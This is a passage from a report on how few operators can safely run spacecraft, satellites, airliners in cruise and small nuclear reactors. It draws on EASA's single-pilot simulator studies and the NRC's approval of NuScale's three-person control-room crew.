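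In this case, the extra people helped more after the impact than before it. Lazutkin and Foale could add little beforehand because they could not see the ship either. Afterwards, the crew cleared the cables that ran through Spektr's hatch and sealed the module before too much air escaped. Mir had lost about half its power and was turning slowly, and Foale estimated how fast by watching the stars through a window. All three survived. They worked well under more immediate danger than Tsibliyev had faced at the controls. They could hear and feel the leak, and there were several people to deal with it.

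### Uncrewed spacecraft and the night shift

Satellites need far fewer people. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty, 2021) describes American military satellites that teams watch around the clock. If a component fails, the satellite usually switches to a spare by itself and triggers an alarm. The operators confirm that the switch worked, then look for the cause and return the satellite to normal. Other control centres leave a single controller on duty during quiet hours, sometimes for several spacecraft, with engineers on call.

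The job has most of the features Bainbridge worried about. Operators may spend a whole shift on routine checks, often at night in a windowless room, and the automation handles most faults faster than they could. Heinrich and colleagues warn of boredom, complacency and social loafing, but they draw on aviation and other industries because there is little research on satellite operators. Nobody knows how often a lone controller misses a fault.

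Alarms can also make matters worse when many arrive at once. Heinrich and colleagues cite the 1994 explosion at a Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the blast, or one every 2.4 seconds. The system gave 87 percent of them high priority, whereas an industry guideline recommends 5 percent. A controller working alone needs an alarm system that sorts alarms by urgency.

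A single controller is often enough because most spacecraft have a safe state. After a serious fault, a typical probe turns its solar panels towards the Sun, shuts down whatever it does not need and waits for instructions. The controller then mainly has to notice the fault and call the right engineer, and a delay of some hours may mean only lost observations. A wrong command can do more harm than no command. When the Sun is about to block signals to Mars, controllers therefore give the spacecraft there a simple list of tasks and regular health checks, according to NASA JPL's *Mars in a Minute*. They send no commands during the blockage, because a spacecraft could misinterpret a partial one, and some of the team go on holiday.

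A ship carrying people could use some of this design by shutting down experiments and holding a steady course until Earth replies, but it would have to keep its air supply running.

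## Airliners with one pilot at the controls

An airliner in cruise cannot shut down and wait for instructions as a space probe can, because it has to keep flying and land before its fuel runs out. European rules require two pilots at the controls of every airline jet, and of any other airliner with more than nine passenger seats. US airlines must also use at least two pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the European rules, has examined two proposals that would leave one pilot alone at the controls.

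### The two proposals

In extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots work together during take-off, climb, descent and landing, but in cruise one flies alone while the other sleeps. Manufacturers planned for each solo segment to last 120 to 150 minutes. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies from take-off to landing with no other pilot aboard.

Airline pilots are already sometimes alone at the controls, for instance when the other pilot goes to the toilet. European guidance also allows "controlled rest", in which one of two pilots naps for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to wake up fully. On the longest flights, airlines carry a third or fourth pilot so that pilots can take turns sleeping while two stay at the controls.

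The first proposal would leave one pilot at the controls during cruise instead of two. On a flight that cruises for ten hours, three pilots keeping two at the controls each work for 6 hours 40 minutes and rest for 3 hours 20 minutes. If two pilots take turns instead, each rests for five hours and the airline needs one fewer pilot, but each also works for five hours alone. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), an article from ALPA, the largest North American pilots' union, reports that the industry's stated reasons are lower costs and longer sleep on board.

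Manufacturers argue that cockpit automation already handles most of the work in cruise, and that better aircraft systems, new procedures and training can make up for the missing pilot. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists Airbus's design aims, which include managing drowsiness and incapacitation, reducing workload, helping the pilot with system failures and allowing a safe toilet break. Some small aircraft can already make an emergency descent or land by themselves. If something goes wrong, the solo pilot can wake a colleague a few steps away, and so is less isolated than most lone operators.

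EASA's *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)*, a rulemaking plan written before the research was finished, largely accepted this approach in principle. It would limit solo cruise to specially certified aircraft and require more support from the airline's control centre. Solo pilots would also need extra qualifications and a mental-health screening and support programme.

Pilots' unions object that the second pilot is one of the main safety systems. Simons and Maher (2025) make the medical case in a paper that ALPA hosts. They argue that existing medical standards for pilots assume a two-pilot cockpit, and that sensors cannot yet reliably detect an incapacitated pilot. They also doubt that data from today's long flights, where two people are always awake at the controls, can predict how bored or sleepy a solo pilot will become, and they note that a solo pilot may urgently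 need the toilet. Researchers can test these claims, though unions have an interest in keeping pilots' jobs, just as manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that need fewer pilots.

### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study both proposals. The researchers reviewed earlier work, surveyed pilots, ran two simulator experiments and published their conclusions in June 2025. The project was politically delicate, and both manufacturers and pilots' associations advised it. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) records that the planned public closing event became a restricted meeting with 28 participants.

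Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) put nine crews of two through two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich for the first experiment in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*. In each, the captain left the cockpit to "rest" and the other pilot flew alone. The captains did not sleep but waited in a briefing room or at the coffee bar until the solo pilot called them back.

In one scenario, a passenger on a flight to Buenos Aires became dizzy ten minutes into the solo segment, lost consciousness, recovered, and then became critically ill. Bad weather closed the airport at Lisbon, the obvious place to land. Four of the nine solo pilots called the captain back after the first or second report from the cabin, while the other five waited until a doctor on board asked for an immediate landing. Those who called early tended to have less work because they could share the planning.

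The solo pilot therefore has to decide alone when to call for help. Waking a colleague disrupts the rest that the remainder of the flight depends on. Some pilots said they would probably have waited even longer on a real flight. Pilots in the debriefings also expected experienced colleagues to wait longer than junior ones, so experience may not solve the problem.

Three of the five who waited chose a diversion airport before the captain returned. One of them turned towards Lisbon, having missed the notice that it was closed. The crew noticed the closure only after the captain returned and the two reviewed their options together. They then chose Faro. The mistake would have added a few minutes of flying, though it could have mattered more if they had noticed it on the approach. Having a second pilot in the cockpit did not always prevent this error. In another crew, the captain returned and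 was the first to choose Lisbon, without noticing the closure.

The other scenario was harder. On a flight to San Francisco, one hydraulic system overheated, and a second began losing fluid just as the captain returned. The solo pilot still had to handle both failures alone, because the experiment barred the captain from acting for 15 minutes after being called, to simulate grogginess after sleep. Solo pilots rated the mental demand at a median of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3.0 in the medical scenario. Individual ratings covered the whole scale, from 0 to 10.

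Six of the nine captains broke the 15-minute rule in this scenario, and five did in the medical one. They entered data, calculated landing distances or joined in decisions. They were wide awake, so their impatience was reasonable. Even so, captains are unlikely to follow a procedure that requires them to sit still during a real emergency.

Returning captains also rated their awareness of the medical situation higher than the solo pilots rated theirs, with medians of 49.6 and 39.0 on a scale from 4 to 70. The researchers had expected the reverse, since the captains had missed the start. The captains may have rated themselves higher because they did not know what they had missed.

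The experiment exposed ways in which solo flying can go wrong, but it could not show how often they would occur. No crew flew the same emergencies with both pilots present throughout, so there is no baseline for the Lisbon error or the high workload.

### Five crews, real sleep and an engine fire

In the second experiment, the resting pilots did sleep (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025, *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*). The researchers wanted ten crews but recruited five in ten months, partly because they could not pay participants. The pilots reported to an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig at 03:00 after about three and a half hours' sleep. At 06:30 the captain began flying alone while the first officer slept in the next seat with electrodes on his face.

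Two crews completed a 150-minute solo segment, during which their first officers slept for an average of 99 minutes. For the other three crews, the segment ended after 67 minutes, when news came that the destination airport had closed. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The first two crews had the same fire about an hour after the first officer woke.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while alone, which is the source of the often-quoted figure of 80 percent of crews. Several believed they had briefly fallen asleep, and one said he was so tired that he would soon have ended the segment himself. Both captains who flew the full segment also reported being very bored.

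Being alone was probably not the only cause. The captains had slept little and could not have the caffeine or food they would normally use to stay alert. Some avoided moving about or calling air traffic control for fear of waking their colleague, so a sleeping colleague nearby can make the solo pilot's job harder. Because nobody flew the same early shift with a colleague awake, the experiment cannot separate the effect of being alone from that of too little sleep.

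The crews' average response times to the engine fire were similar for the most urgent actions:

| Minutes from fire warning to action | First officer awake about 4 minutes (3 crews) | First officer awake about an hour (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine set to idle | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Fire button pressed | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Second extinguisher released | 2.0 | 1.8 |
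| Fire warning cleared | 6.1 | 2.3 |

The large gap in the last row comes mostly from one crew that took 11 minutes, and clearing the warning is not urgent. But one of the three newly woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs and checked his own work as best he could. One case in three is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 90 percent.

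These crews handled the fire no worse just after an interrupted solo segment. However, both groups had flown a solo segment, so the study compared crews whose second pilot had just woken with crews whose second pilot had been up for an hour. It did not compare solo cruise with a normal two-pilot flight. The crews also trained for engine fires and had a fixed procedure to follow. Just after waking, sleepiness tends to harm accuracy more than speed. The researchers did not analyse the harder decision of where to land, because that would have needed many more crews.

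One captain slowed down after the airport closed to give his first officer time to wake. He later wondered whether arrangements like this could lead pilots to make unsafe decisions. Crews also found it hard to start working as a team again, and a faster alarm would not solve that problem.

### Minutes to wake, seconds to act

The sleeping pilot's delay matters most in a sudden emergency. The study's main report, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), assumes that sleep inertia lasts up to 35 minutes and fades exponentially. If 95 percent of the impairment has gone after 35 minutes, about 71 percent remains at four minutes, 28 percent at 15 and 18 percent at 20. On that assumption, the first officers in the A320 experiment were still badly affected when the fire began, although they carried out most of the urgent steps on time.

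It is uncertain how well this curve fits pilots. Sauvet, Beauchamps and Cabon reviewed the research on sleep inertia and called its extension to pilots' performance hypothetical. Sleep inertia is worse after sleep loss and after waking from deep sleep. The two newly woken first officers with usable recordings had both been in light sleep, and it was morning, so a pilot woken from deep sleep at 3 a.m. might do worse. Pilots cannot judge their own impairment well, because people who have just woken tend to overestimate how well they can perform.

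A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves far less time. At 35,000 feet, a person without an oxygen mask typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A pilot resting in a bunk would have to wake, understand the alarm, find a mask and put it on within that time. Rutten and colleagues could not say whether 15 seconds is enough.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Useful consciousness without oxygen at 35,000 feet | 15 to 30 seconds |
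| Captain back in the cockpit in the A350 experiment (awake when called) | About 2 to 3 minutes |
| Recovery period in the A350 experiment | 15 minutes |
| Recovery period after a nap under European guidance | 20 minutes |
| Longest sleep inertia the study allowed for | 35 minutes |

Despite these times, a pressure loss during solo cruise need not be fatal. A solo pilot who is awake can put on a mask within seconds, and the study assumed that the aircraft would start its own emergency descent. But if the solo pilot has fallen asleep or fumbles the mask, the resting pilot is the only person who could help, and may lose consciousness before waking properly. A normal crew has two pilots in their seats with masks within reach.

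Most emergencies allow more time than this, and some, such as a failing fuel pump or a distant storm, can wait 20 minutes. A fire must be dealt with sooner, and Rutten and colleagues assume that the solo pilot would put a groggy colleague to work on it at once. A good procedure would therefore list what a newly woken pilot may do, such as reading out a checklist or carrying an extinguisher, instead of banning all activity for a fixed time.

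Toilet breaks create the same problem without any emergency. Healthy pilots average a little more than two hours between visits, while a segment may last two and a half hours. A solo pilot who cannot wait has to hand the aircraft to someone who has just woken.

### Noticing that the pilot is unwell

In a two-pilot cockpit, each pilot watches the other. American accident data from the 1980s include 51 cases of pilot incapacitation in scheduled airline service, and the other pilot landed the aircraft safely every time. Charter and similar operations had 32 cases, all on single-pilot flights, and 32 deaths. Those aircraft lacked modern automatic landing systems, so the figures overstate the difference a second pilot would make in an airliner of the 2020s, but they are still the best direct evidence that a second pilot saves lives.

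When one pilot flies while the other sleeps, the sleeping pilot can still take over, but only if something wakes him. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took a minute and a half on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. EASA's researchers used this as the standard that a system monitoring the flying pilot has to match.

Sudden collapse is very rare, but milder impairment is much more common by pilots' own accounts. In the project's survey, which drew 6,300 responses, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would occur in about one in 200 solo segments lasting two and a half hours. The survey did not define the term, many answers probably described ordinary tiredness, and pilots who had seen such cases may have been more likely to respond. However,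 the survey also missed any cases that colleagues failed to notice.

No single instrument detects everything that a colleague can. Each candidate has a different gap:

- A camera can measure how often and how long the eyes close, which is useful for drowsiness. Sunglasses and changing light can defeat it, and a confused pilot may have his eyes wide open.
- Heart-rate sensors can pick up some medical emergencies but not poor judgement. Electrodes that record brain activity are too intrusive for pilots to accept on every flight.
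- Software can look for illogical control inputs, but in cruise a healthy pilot may make none for a long time.
- A prompt that the pilot must answer, like a ship's watch alarm, shows that somebody is responsive but not that he is thinking clearly.
- Cabin crew can look in and talk to the pilot. If they come every 15 minutes, a collapse will go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as with a colleague in the next seat. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

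Software can monitor a pilot fast enough, but it has difficulty recognising the many forms that impairment can take. A European project described by CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, combined a camera with a wristband that tracks heart rate and breathing. Its software processes images in under 25 milliseconds, fast enough to catch a blink. A colleague can notice sweating, a change in skin colour or an odd remark, and then ask a question.

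Combining instruments would cover more of these forms but could produce more false alarms. Suppose real impairment occurs twice per 1,000 hours, and the combined system catches every case but raises ten false alarms in the same period. Five of every six alarms would then be false, and each would wake the sleeping pilot. Crews might distrust the system or switch it off, as the crew of the *Danio* did with their watch alarm.

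A system that monitors the pilot's condition also cannot detect whether he is bored enough to miss things, because he may still look well. Hamann (2026) warns that long stretches of undemanding monitoring can make a lone pilot in a highly automated cockpit disengage and lose track of the situation.

### What a second pilot's checks are worth

Airline pilots also check each other's actions. For example, one sets a new altitude and the other confirms it. Software can check predictable tasks by comparing an entry with the flight plan or the aircraft's limits, but it is much less able to judge whether to turn back or continue. Solo pilots have to check those decisions themselves, and someone who has misread a notice once may well misread it again, so the two checks have a correlation close to one.

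EASA's researchers found no technology or procedure that fully replaces this cross-check. They did not measure how many errors the cross-check catches. Skitka's null result for student pairs is weak evidence about trained airline crews.

In a simulator study by NASA and the FAA, published by Bailey, Kramer and colleagues in 2017, airline pilots flew normal flights and handled system failures in one of three arrangements: as a normal two-pilot crew, as a reduced crew with one pilot resting during cruise, or alone. Pilots flying alone reported a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews, and rated safety and their own performance significantly lower. Yet pilots in all three arrangements overcame every failure.

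Manufacturers can point out that solo pilots coped in this experiment even though the cockpit was designed for two. Unions can reply that the pilots judged solo flying less safe, and that coping with a handful of simulated failures is weak evidence of safety when airlines make tens of millions of flights a year. The unions' reading seems stronger for policy. If a second pilot prevented a disaster in one out of a hundred serious failures, a study of this size would probably miss the benefit, but airlines make enough flights for such disasters to occur. The experiment also did not test solo cruise at the end of a long night, since its purpose was to measure how crews deal with failures.

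### When the lone pilot is the danger

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit shortly after the aircraft reached cruising altitude on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain tried to break in. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that Lubitz had acted deliberately. Doctors had treated him for mental illness in the preceding months, but none had alerted the airline or the authorities.

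An incapacitation monitor would have been little use because Lubitz was awake. The cockpit recorder picked up his steady breathing during the descent. Screening might have helped, and EASA's plan for solo cruise included it. But it depends partly on what pilots disclose, and a pilot who expects to lose his licence over an illness has a strong reason to hide it.

EASA first responded by recommending that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, with a flight attendant stepping in when a pilot left. In 2016 it let airlines assess the risks and decide for themselves whether to do this. An attendant can open the door to the other pilot, but few attendants could fly the aircraft. Solo cruise would instead increase the time a pilot spends alone, from a few minutes to more than two hours at a time.

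The crash happened with a normal crew, when the captain left for a toilet break, so it does not show how much risk longer solo segments would add. They would give a suicidal pilot more chances to act and more certainty that nobody would return soon. They would also make it harder to keep the cockpit door secure. If the resting pilot can always open it, a hijacker may be able to force him to, but if the solo pilot can keep it locked, the captain may again be shut out. Letting controllers on the ground take over the aircraft would avoid that choice but give hackers a new target.

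### One pilot for the whole flight

In single-pilot operations, there is no second pilot to wake. If the pilot collapses just after take-off or on the approach, the aircraft may hit the ground within seconds, so it has to detect the collapse almost at once and then fly and land itself. Rutten and colleagues point out that such an aircraft would be nearly autonomous. The pilot would mostly watch it and would have to make a difficult decision at some unpredictable moment, a job that Bainbridge thought people do badly.

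Authorities already certify some small jets, such as the Cessna Citation 525 and the HondaJet, to fly with one pilot. But regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because an accident kills fewer people, so these certifications are weak support for flying large airliners with one pilot.

A pilot on the ground could do some of the missing second pilot's work. Giving every flight its own ground pilot would save no labour and would make communication harder, so most proposals have one person look after several flights and give one of them full attention when necessary. If each of 20 flights needed that attention 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more would need it at once about 1.7 percent of the time. Real emergencies can overlap more often than this, because a storm or a closed airport affects many flights together. The ground pilot would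 also depend on a secure radio link, and might be as bored as the pilot in the air before a sudden call for help.

Another proposal is to train a flight attendant as a backup pilot. This would put a second person on board who could land the plane, but the attendant would almost never pilot an airliner, so keeping up that skill would be difficult and expensive.

### Equal safety not shown

Rutten and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that solo cruise could not currently be shown to offer "an equivalent level of safety" to normal two-pilot flying, mainly because of incapacitation, sleep inertia and the loss of cross-checking. They also concluded that these and other significant problems had to be solved before single-pilot operations could begin.

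They did not find that solo cruise is less safe. They used today's cockpit as the reference and could not assess whether the systems meant to replace the second pilot would work, because manufacturers had not given them details. Solo cruise could even make some flights safer, if pilots who have slept longer land the aircraft better. Of the two first officers who had a full rest in the A320 experiment, one was clearly less tired than his captain afterwards and the other was not.

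In aviation, though, anyone who wants to remove a safeguard has to prove that flying would be as safe without it, and flight records alone could hardly prove that. Suppose normal airliners have one fatal accident in five million flights. To show with 95 percent confidence that solo cruise is no worse, airlines would need about 15 million solo-cruise flights without a fatal accident. Manufacturers therefore have to show that something else can do each of the second pilot's jobs at least as well.

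They may also have less to gain than the smaller crew suggests. Assuming that limits on pilots' duty hours stay as they are, the study predicted costs for new systems and training but no clear savings. Airlines would save money only if regulators let two pilots make flights that now need three or four. On such a flight, an emergency or a tired solo pilot could cut the other pilot's rest short, and the crew might then reach the limit of safe duty before the destination.

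EASA has since shifted its rulemaking towards new cockpit technology for two-pilot crews. As of June 2026, it held that a "smart cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and monitor the crew's alertness, might one day allow new ways of operating, but only after proving its benefit in normal two-pilot flights. This is a sensible order for testing monitoring systems because, with two pilots awake, researchers can compare what the system detects in one pilot with what the other notices, and a missed alarm need not be dangerous.

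It will leave one gap, however. *Report on pilot fatigue and human performance* (Marsman, Karwal and Simons, 2024) reviewed the literature for the same project and, according to the project's final report, found no solid evidence on how spending long periods alone in a cockpit affects a pilot. Flights with two pilots awake cannot provide that evidence. Researchers could gather some of it in simulators by having rested and tired pilots fly whole nights, both alone and in pairs, with rare failures that trigger no alarm.

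## Reactor control rooms: how a regulator sets a minimum crew

EASA's researchers lacked details of the technology they had to judge. The NRC avoids this problem by making a reactor's designer supply the evidence first. A designer who wants fewer operators than the rules require has to list everything people at the plant must do, propose a crew, and test that crew in a simulator against targets set beforehand. In 2021 the American company NuScale won approval this way for three operators to run up to twelve small reactors from one room.

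### Counting reactors and control rooms

The usual minimum comes from a federal rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m). The NRC wrote it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where operators misread the state of a reactor and part of its core melted. Interim criteria followed in 1980, and the rule took effect on 1 January 1984, according to NRC's *Task HF1*. It sets the number of licensed people on each shift by the number of reactors and control rooms. When every reactor on a site is running, the minimum is:

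| Reactors | Control rooms | Senior operators | Operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Each row has one more senior operator than control rooms, and as many operators as reactors and control rooms combined. The NRC explained in its 1980 criteria that every control room needs a senior operator at all times, so a site with one room needs a second one to let the shift supervisor walk around the plant. The rule also requires a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor, and the additional operator in each room can presumably relieve them.

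The table covers only licensed operators. NRC's *Issue 175* notes that the requirements for fire brigades and emergency staff are separate.

This approach worked for large reactors that resembled one another, but it adds a person for every reactor, no matter how little attention the reactor needs. The table stops at three reactors, but if its pattern continued, twelve reactors in one room would need two senior operators and 13 operators. Filling those 15 posts around the clock would take about 63 to 74 people, compared with 13 to 15 people for three posts.

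### From a list of tasks to a crew

The alternative starts with a task analysis, as described in *Human Factors Engineering*, the NRC's 2020 review of NuScale's design. For each task, the designer records what a person must do, which alarms, displays and controls they need, how the task depends on other tasks, how many people it takes and what those people must know.

The designer then estimates how long each task takes by adding up the time operators need to think, move and wait for the equipment to respond. For tasks that prevent serious accidents, the time available comes from a probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of how accidents could develop and how likely they are. If a task takes nearly all the time available, the designer has to change the plant or the crew.

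Next, the designer proposes a crew and picks the conditions most likely to overload it. In its guidance, the NRC suggests testing faults in several reactors at once, mentally demanding tasks, tiring repetitive work, and the few actions that could prevent core damage. Trained operators face these conditions in a simulator that copies the planned control room.

The main test is whether the crew finishes the necessary tasks in time. Operators also rate their workload on a scale from 0 to 100 and, at scheduled points, answer questions about what the plant is doing. These measures matter because a crew can finish in time while misunderstanding the plant, or while working so hard that it could not handle one more problem.

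### Adding water before the core is damaged

For example, in one scenario in NuScale (2021), which contains both the company's staffing plan and the NRC's evaluation of it, several safety systems fail in one of the reactors, which NuScale calls modules. The operators must add water to the containment, the vessel around the reactor, to avoid core damage or a large release of radiation. NuScale estimates that they would have about 90 minutes in the worst case. The NRC's 2020 review gives about 30 minutes as the tightest limit for the two actions of this kind, so it is worth trying both time limits.

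Suppose the task analysis gives these times, which are invented for illustration:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Notice the alarm and confirm that the water level is falling | 3 |
| Open the procedure and agree on the action | 5 |
| Set the valves and start the pump | 7 |
| Check that the level is recovering | 5 |
| Total | 20 |

Suppose also that the designer has promised to fail any run in which the crew takes more than 80 percent of the time available. The crew then has 72 minutes under the 90-minute limit and 24 under the 30-minute limit, so a crew that takes 20 minutes passes under either. If a fault in another module delays the crew by ten minutes, the crew finishes in 30 minutes. That still passes easily under the 90-minute limit but fails under the 30-minute limit, where a crew in a real accident would have had no time to spare.

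The example shows why designers have to set the pass mark before the test. Otherwise, a designer who saw a crew take 28 minutes could decide that 30 was good enough. NuScale set its margins in advance, but the public documents omit the figures.

### How six operators became three

NuScale first proposed six licensed operators for twelve modules. In August 2016 it tested two crews of six on three scenarios each: the loss of water described above, a disturbance affecting several modules, and a large failure of the automation. Both crews passed, so in May 2019 the company tested two crews of three on three new scenarios.

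In one of the new scenarios, the designers made core damage unavoidable to put the crew under stress. A second combined a serious accident in one module with events in another. In the third, a single event affected every module, and the crew had to shut them all down by hand, though without time pressure.

The crews completed every task that had a time limit. They left only one task unfinished, an administrative one that they dropped to deal with a more urgent problem. On average, 97 percent of their answers about the state of the plant were correct. Average workload for the three positions ranged from 13 to 21 out of 100, with a single peak of 80 for a supervisor in the no-win scenario.

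These are good results from very few runs. Two crews completed three scenarios each, and six successes in six attempts are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 39 percent, even if the runs are treated as independent. NuScale had also rerun the 2016 scenarios with the smaller crews, who met the time limits, but that adds only a little evidence. The case for three operators therefore rests mostly on how little they have to do. According to the NRC's *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021), automatic systems can keep each module safe for at least 72 hours without any human action in the accidents that the plant must be designed to withstand.

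All three crew members had started every test in the control room, so the NRC's reviewers asked what would happen if one was elsewhere on the site when an accident began. NuScale replied that two people could begin any necessary action and leave the paperwork until the third returned. The NRC accepted this because one person can carry out either of the two important actions.

The approved crew is two senior operators and one operator. A senior operator must always be in the control room, with another licensed person at the controls. This plan broke with decades of practice, but it still does not allow a lone operator in the room.

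Approval came in May 2021, with conditions:

- The safety analysis cannot count on any operator action in the accidents that the plant must be designed to withstand.
- In more extreme accidents, there can be only two important human actions. Both must be easy to recognise and possible for one operator to perform from the control room.
- The control room has to keep the displays and alarms that the crews used, including alarms linked directly to written procedures.
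- Other people have to handle refuelling, firefighting, medical emergencies and calls to outside agencies.

The last condition means that "three operators" refers only to the control-room crew, not the whole shift. A plant's owner would also need an exemption from the ordinary staffing rules to use the plan. The NRC lists the plan in *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval*, which covers a newer NuScale design. But when the NRC reviewed that design, its control room was not finished, so later checks must confirm that the tests still apply.

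### The adviser NuScale removed

NuScale's plan also removed the shift technical advisor, an engineer who watches and advises the crew. The NRC created this position after Three Mile Island and originally barred the advisor from operating the controls or giving orders. In 2021 every operating American power reactor still had one on shift, although at some plants a senior operator also filled the role.

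NuScale found 27 tasks that the adviser would have done. Seventeen were oversight tasks that the control room supervisor also had, so the company left them to the supervisor alone, reasoning that this would hardly change the supervisor's workload. That is probably true, but the company treated the adviser's second check as duplicated work, and that check was a large part of the reason for having an adviser.

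This was the main doubt of Dennis Bley, a member of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel that advises the NRC. In *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, Bley accepted the change for NuScale but wrote that the NRC's staff had addressed only workload and education. The staff had pointed out that the second senior operator could advise the supervisor, but that person is also operating the plant and can become absorbed in the same mistaken idea as everyone else.

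Bley cited an experiment by the Halden Project, a research programme in Norway, that tried the adviser in three places: at the supervisor's desk, at an adjacent desk with separate displays, and in another room with displays. Researchers saw groupthink, in which a group stops questioning its own view, when the adviser sat at either desk in the control room, but not when the adviser was in another room. The adviser also did the job better from the other room. Crews preferred having the adviser beside them, where the supervisor often used the adviser as an extra pair of hands.

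The NRC's staff gave the result little weight because the groupthink had caused no harm in the experiment. Bley replied that this was luck. His reply is convincing up to a point, since a bad habit can be harmless many times before it does harm. However, an experiment in which nothing went wrong can't show how many accidents a separate adviser would prevent. It does suggest that a planner with money for a second person to monitor the system should consider placing that person away from the first, so that the two are less likely to miss the same things.

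The full Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the three-person crew. Its *NuScale Topical Report* (2021) recommended adding an independent engineer while the first plant starts up and gains experience with several modules, but the conditions of approval do not require one. The committee also warned that operators could become overconfident in the computer displays, and asked for drills in which the displays partly fail, which can be more confusing than a complete failure.

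### Part 53 and plants that need no human help

NuScale had to argue for an exception to a rule written for other reactors. The newer rules, 10 CFR Part 53, instead let designers derive the crew from an analysis of the plant, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) explains. The final version took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Applicants can still use the older rules.

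Part 53 creates a category called "self-reliant-mitigation facilities". The law firm Perkins Coie describes these as plants whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on people to deal with the accidents in the safety analysis. Their operators can work under a general licence instead of individual ones. These plants may still need people for ordinary operation, maintenance, security and accidents outside the analysis.

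The rules also keep part of the technical adviser's job. Under NRC guidance for reviewing staffing plans, a plan must describe how the operators on shift will get engineering help, in all plant conditions, when they face something their procedures and training do not cover. The engineer does not have to be in the control room, which fits the Halden result, but an engineer who waits for a call can't notice a problem the operators have missed.

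Operating a reactor remotely is a larger step than reducing its crew. *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, from the summary site PolicyRisk, reports that Part 53 was written with both in mind. Developers of microreactors, which are small enough to supply a mine or a military base, want remote operation because a full crew could cost too much relative to what the plant earns from its power. A remote operator can lose contact with the reactor, so the plant has to reach a safe state by itself, as a driverless car does when it stops.

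As of early December 2026, the NRC does not appear to have licensed any commercial power reactor to run with one operator, or with none on site. Few applicants have had time to use the new rules. Applicants may soon have more evidence to offer, because an October 2026 NRC rule lets them rely on earlier government approvals of demonstration reactors.

Another change could reduce independent scrutiny of small crews. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) describes a rule that focuses the advisory committee on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The first reactor without operators on site would surely qualify, but a later one might not, even if its site or crew differed in ways that mattered for safety.

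### Why one operator might be enough

Devanney's *Manning Madness* compares nuclear plants with gas plants and argues that the nuclear plants employ too many people. One 147-megawatt gas plant near Dayton, Ohio, has no staff on site, and large gas plants run with three people per shift. The comparison misses the important fact that a reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown. A gas turbine stops producing heat when its fuel is cut off, but a reactor core still produces about 6 percent of its full power just after shutdown, and this heat can melt the fuel if nothing carries it away.

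Passive safety is meant to remove that difference. A passive system cools the core by natural forces such as gravity and convection, without pumps or outside power. If it works, an operator who is asleep, confused or dead does not cause an accident.

Even an unreliable operator can then be good enough. For each fault,

chance of an accident = chance that the automatic and passive systems fail × chance that the operator fails.

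Suppose a conventional plant leaves one fault in 1,000 for its crew to fix, and the crew fails once in 200 attempts. Five faults in a million then lead to an accident. If a passive plant leaves only one fault in 100,000 to a lone operator, that operator can fail half the time and the accident rate will be the same.

A long safe period also helps because it gives other operators time to notice the problem. Nine eight-hour shifts start within 72 hours. Even with only one operator per shift, if each has a 50 percent chance of missing the problem, independently of the others, all nine miss it only 0.2 percent of the time. A polar station or spacecraft where the same person is on duty every day doesn't get this benefit unless someone also checks remotely.

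The figure of one in 100,000 is the weak point, because nobody can measure it directly for a new design and the calculation includes only faults that somebody has thought of. If unforeseen faults defeat passive cooling once in 10,000 times, the accident rate with the lone operator is ten times as high. A crew that failed on only a tenth of those faults would then prevent four out of five of the accidents that the lone operator allowed. A good crew therefore matters more when engineers are less certain about the passive system.

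### Test crews who know something will happen

NuScale's operators knew they were in a test. Before the 2019 runs, the company gave them four hours of classroom training on the purpose of the test and the timed actions they might have to take. The operators then spent 30 hours practising in the simulator. The NRC checked that they had not seen the scenarios, and found that only three of the 20 events had come up in practice.

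This was a fair test of whether three people could handle the work, because operators on shift should also know the procedures. It is much weaker evidence that they would notice a problem after months without incident. In the 2016 tests, operators spotted an unexpected rise in one module's power within seconds. Mackworth's subjects, who also knew signals would come, were missing more of them within half an hour.

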